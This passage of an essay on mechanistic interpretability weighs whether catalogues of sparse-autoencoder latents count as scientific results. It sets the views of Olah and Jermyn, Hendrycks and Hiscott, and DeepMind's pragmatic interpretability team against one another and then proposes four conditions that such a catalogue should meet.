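The same applies to a catalogue of latents. "Active on legal documents" describes what a latent does, while "the model's representation of legal language" describes what it is for, and the same list of examples can appear under either heading. Training plays roughly the part that natural selection plays in evolution, so the nearest equivalent to a selected effect is something that training produced because it improved the model's predictions. Geneticists compare a region with DNA that seems to change without selection, and an untrained network could provide a similar baseline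 for latents.

### What interpretability researchers say

Interpretability researchers agree that much remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has authors from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. But researchers disagree about whether describing a network's parts is worth the effort.

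Olah and Jermyn defend qualitative descriptions of features in an essay that Anthropic published in March 2024. They argue that young sciences depend on qualitative discoveries. For example, someone had to see cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Researchers in a young science don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, and a single number gives them little guidance on where to look. Numbers can also be misleading, as when their team tried a new way of training dictionaries that looked promising in the summary statistics and saw the problem only when they inspected the features.

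One proposed test for qualitative results is called the signal of structure. Under this test, an observation is trustworthy if it has a pattern that is too complex to be noise and can only come from the object under study. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass because no flaw in a microscope would produce such detail. They would pass even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects first, so an observation can pass despite some cherry-picking.

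This is a sensible test, but many feature pages fail it. Olah and Jermyn themselves warn that much of the structure in saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a network relied on, comes from the image and not from the network. The patterns on a feature page may likewise come from the text, as Heap and colleagues' results for untrained networks suggest. The weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors are much better evidence, since their pattern doesn't depend on which images the network is shown after training.

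Olah also gives a reason why a catalogue of one network could matter more widely. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that the same features and circuits form in networks with different designs and training data, much as animals share similar anatomies. This claim can be tested. If it is true, we would learn something about other image classifiers from an entry for one.

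Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the whole mechanistic approach is mistaken. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't predict storms by tracking individual molecules. They add that researchers can't compress terabytes of weights into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They list techniques, such as feature visualization and SAEs, that looked promising and then disappointed, and describe the returns from a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent".

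The argument about compression works better against short explanations than against catalogues. A catalogue with a 50-character description for each of Gemma Scope's 30 million latents would fill about 1.5 gigabytes, more than a million times as much as a paragraph, but people could look things up in it without remembering all of it. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because descriptions based on top examples are least reliable for them. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons at once. Hendrycks has helped develop that approach, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the disappointing results they list are real.

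Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a position between these two. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, describes the team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, testable stand-ins for the problems it ultimately wants to solve. It still supports curiosity-driven work, but recommends setting a time limit and then using a proxy task to check whether the work produced anything useful. It also advises trying the simplest methods first. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognises when someone is testing it, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

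Under this programme, a catalogue is a tool and has to outperform tools that take less effort to make. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that work will then survive only if it improves a score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A comment on DeepMind's post adds that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. This is true, but it doesn't help a funder choose between projects, since it is equally hard to predict that a worthless idea will have no uses. The time limit seems a reasonable compromise for a single project. It works less well for a catalogue that many groups will use over several years, because no single task can represent all their purposes.

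### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four conditions that a catalogue should meet to count as a result. Spellman's yeast catalogue illustrates them:

1. **Defined units.** The makers state what qualifies as an entry. In this case it is a gene whose mRNA level passes a test for regular cycles.
2. **Repeatable entries.** Another group that applies the same method to the same kind of yeast should get much the same list.
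3. **A stated scope.** The catalogue covers virtually all yeast genes, but only over the cell cycle and under the conditions of the experiment.
4. **A claim that could fail.** If a listed gene turns out to have steady activity, its entry is wrong.

Olah and Jermyn would probably resist strict definitions at this stage. They think researchers find good definitions by working through examples, so fixing the unit too early could exclude whatever doesn't fit. A provisional definition would address much of this concern. After 2012, ENCODE changed how it described its entries but kept its data. Its rule for inclusion was clear, so critics could be specific about what was wrong.

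Researchers who think many features are continuous could reject the requirement that individual latents be repeatable, since two SAEs may divide the same region differently. The requirement would then have to apply to the whole region, which is reasonable only if someone can identify that region in both dictionaries.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would say that stating a catalogue's scope doesn't make up for the cases outside it. They may well be right about safety work. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, is more optimistic and suggests that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. An occasional gap is acceptable in a survey of what a model knows about geography, but not in a search for hidden goals. In both cases, users need to know where the gaps are likely to be.

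*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are causal as well as falsifiable. A list of the texts that activate each latent could be accurate, repeatable and falsifiable without explaining anything about how the model works. But a result doesn't have to be an explanation. A map of where a bird species nests can be right or wrong even though it doesn't explain why the birds nest there.

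DeepMind's team could accept all four conditions and still decline to make a catalogue, because a true list may be useless. That is a good reason to fund something else, but it doesn't make the list less true, just as a count of the genes in yeast can be correct without having a practical use.
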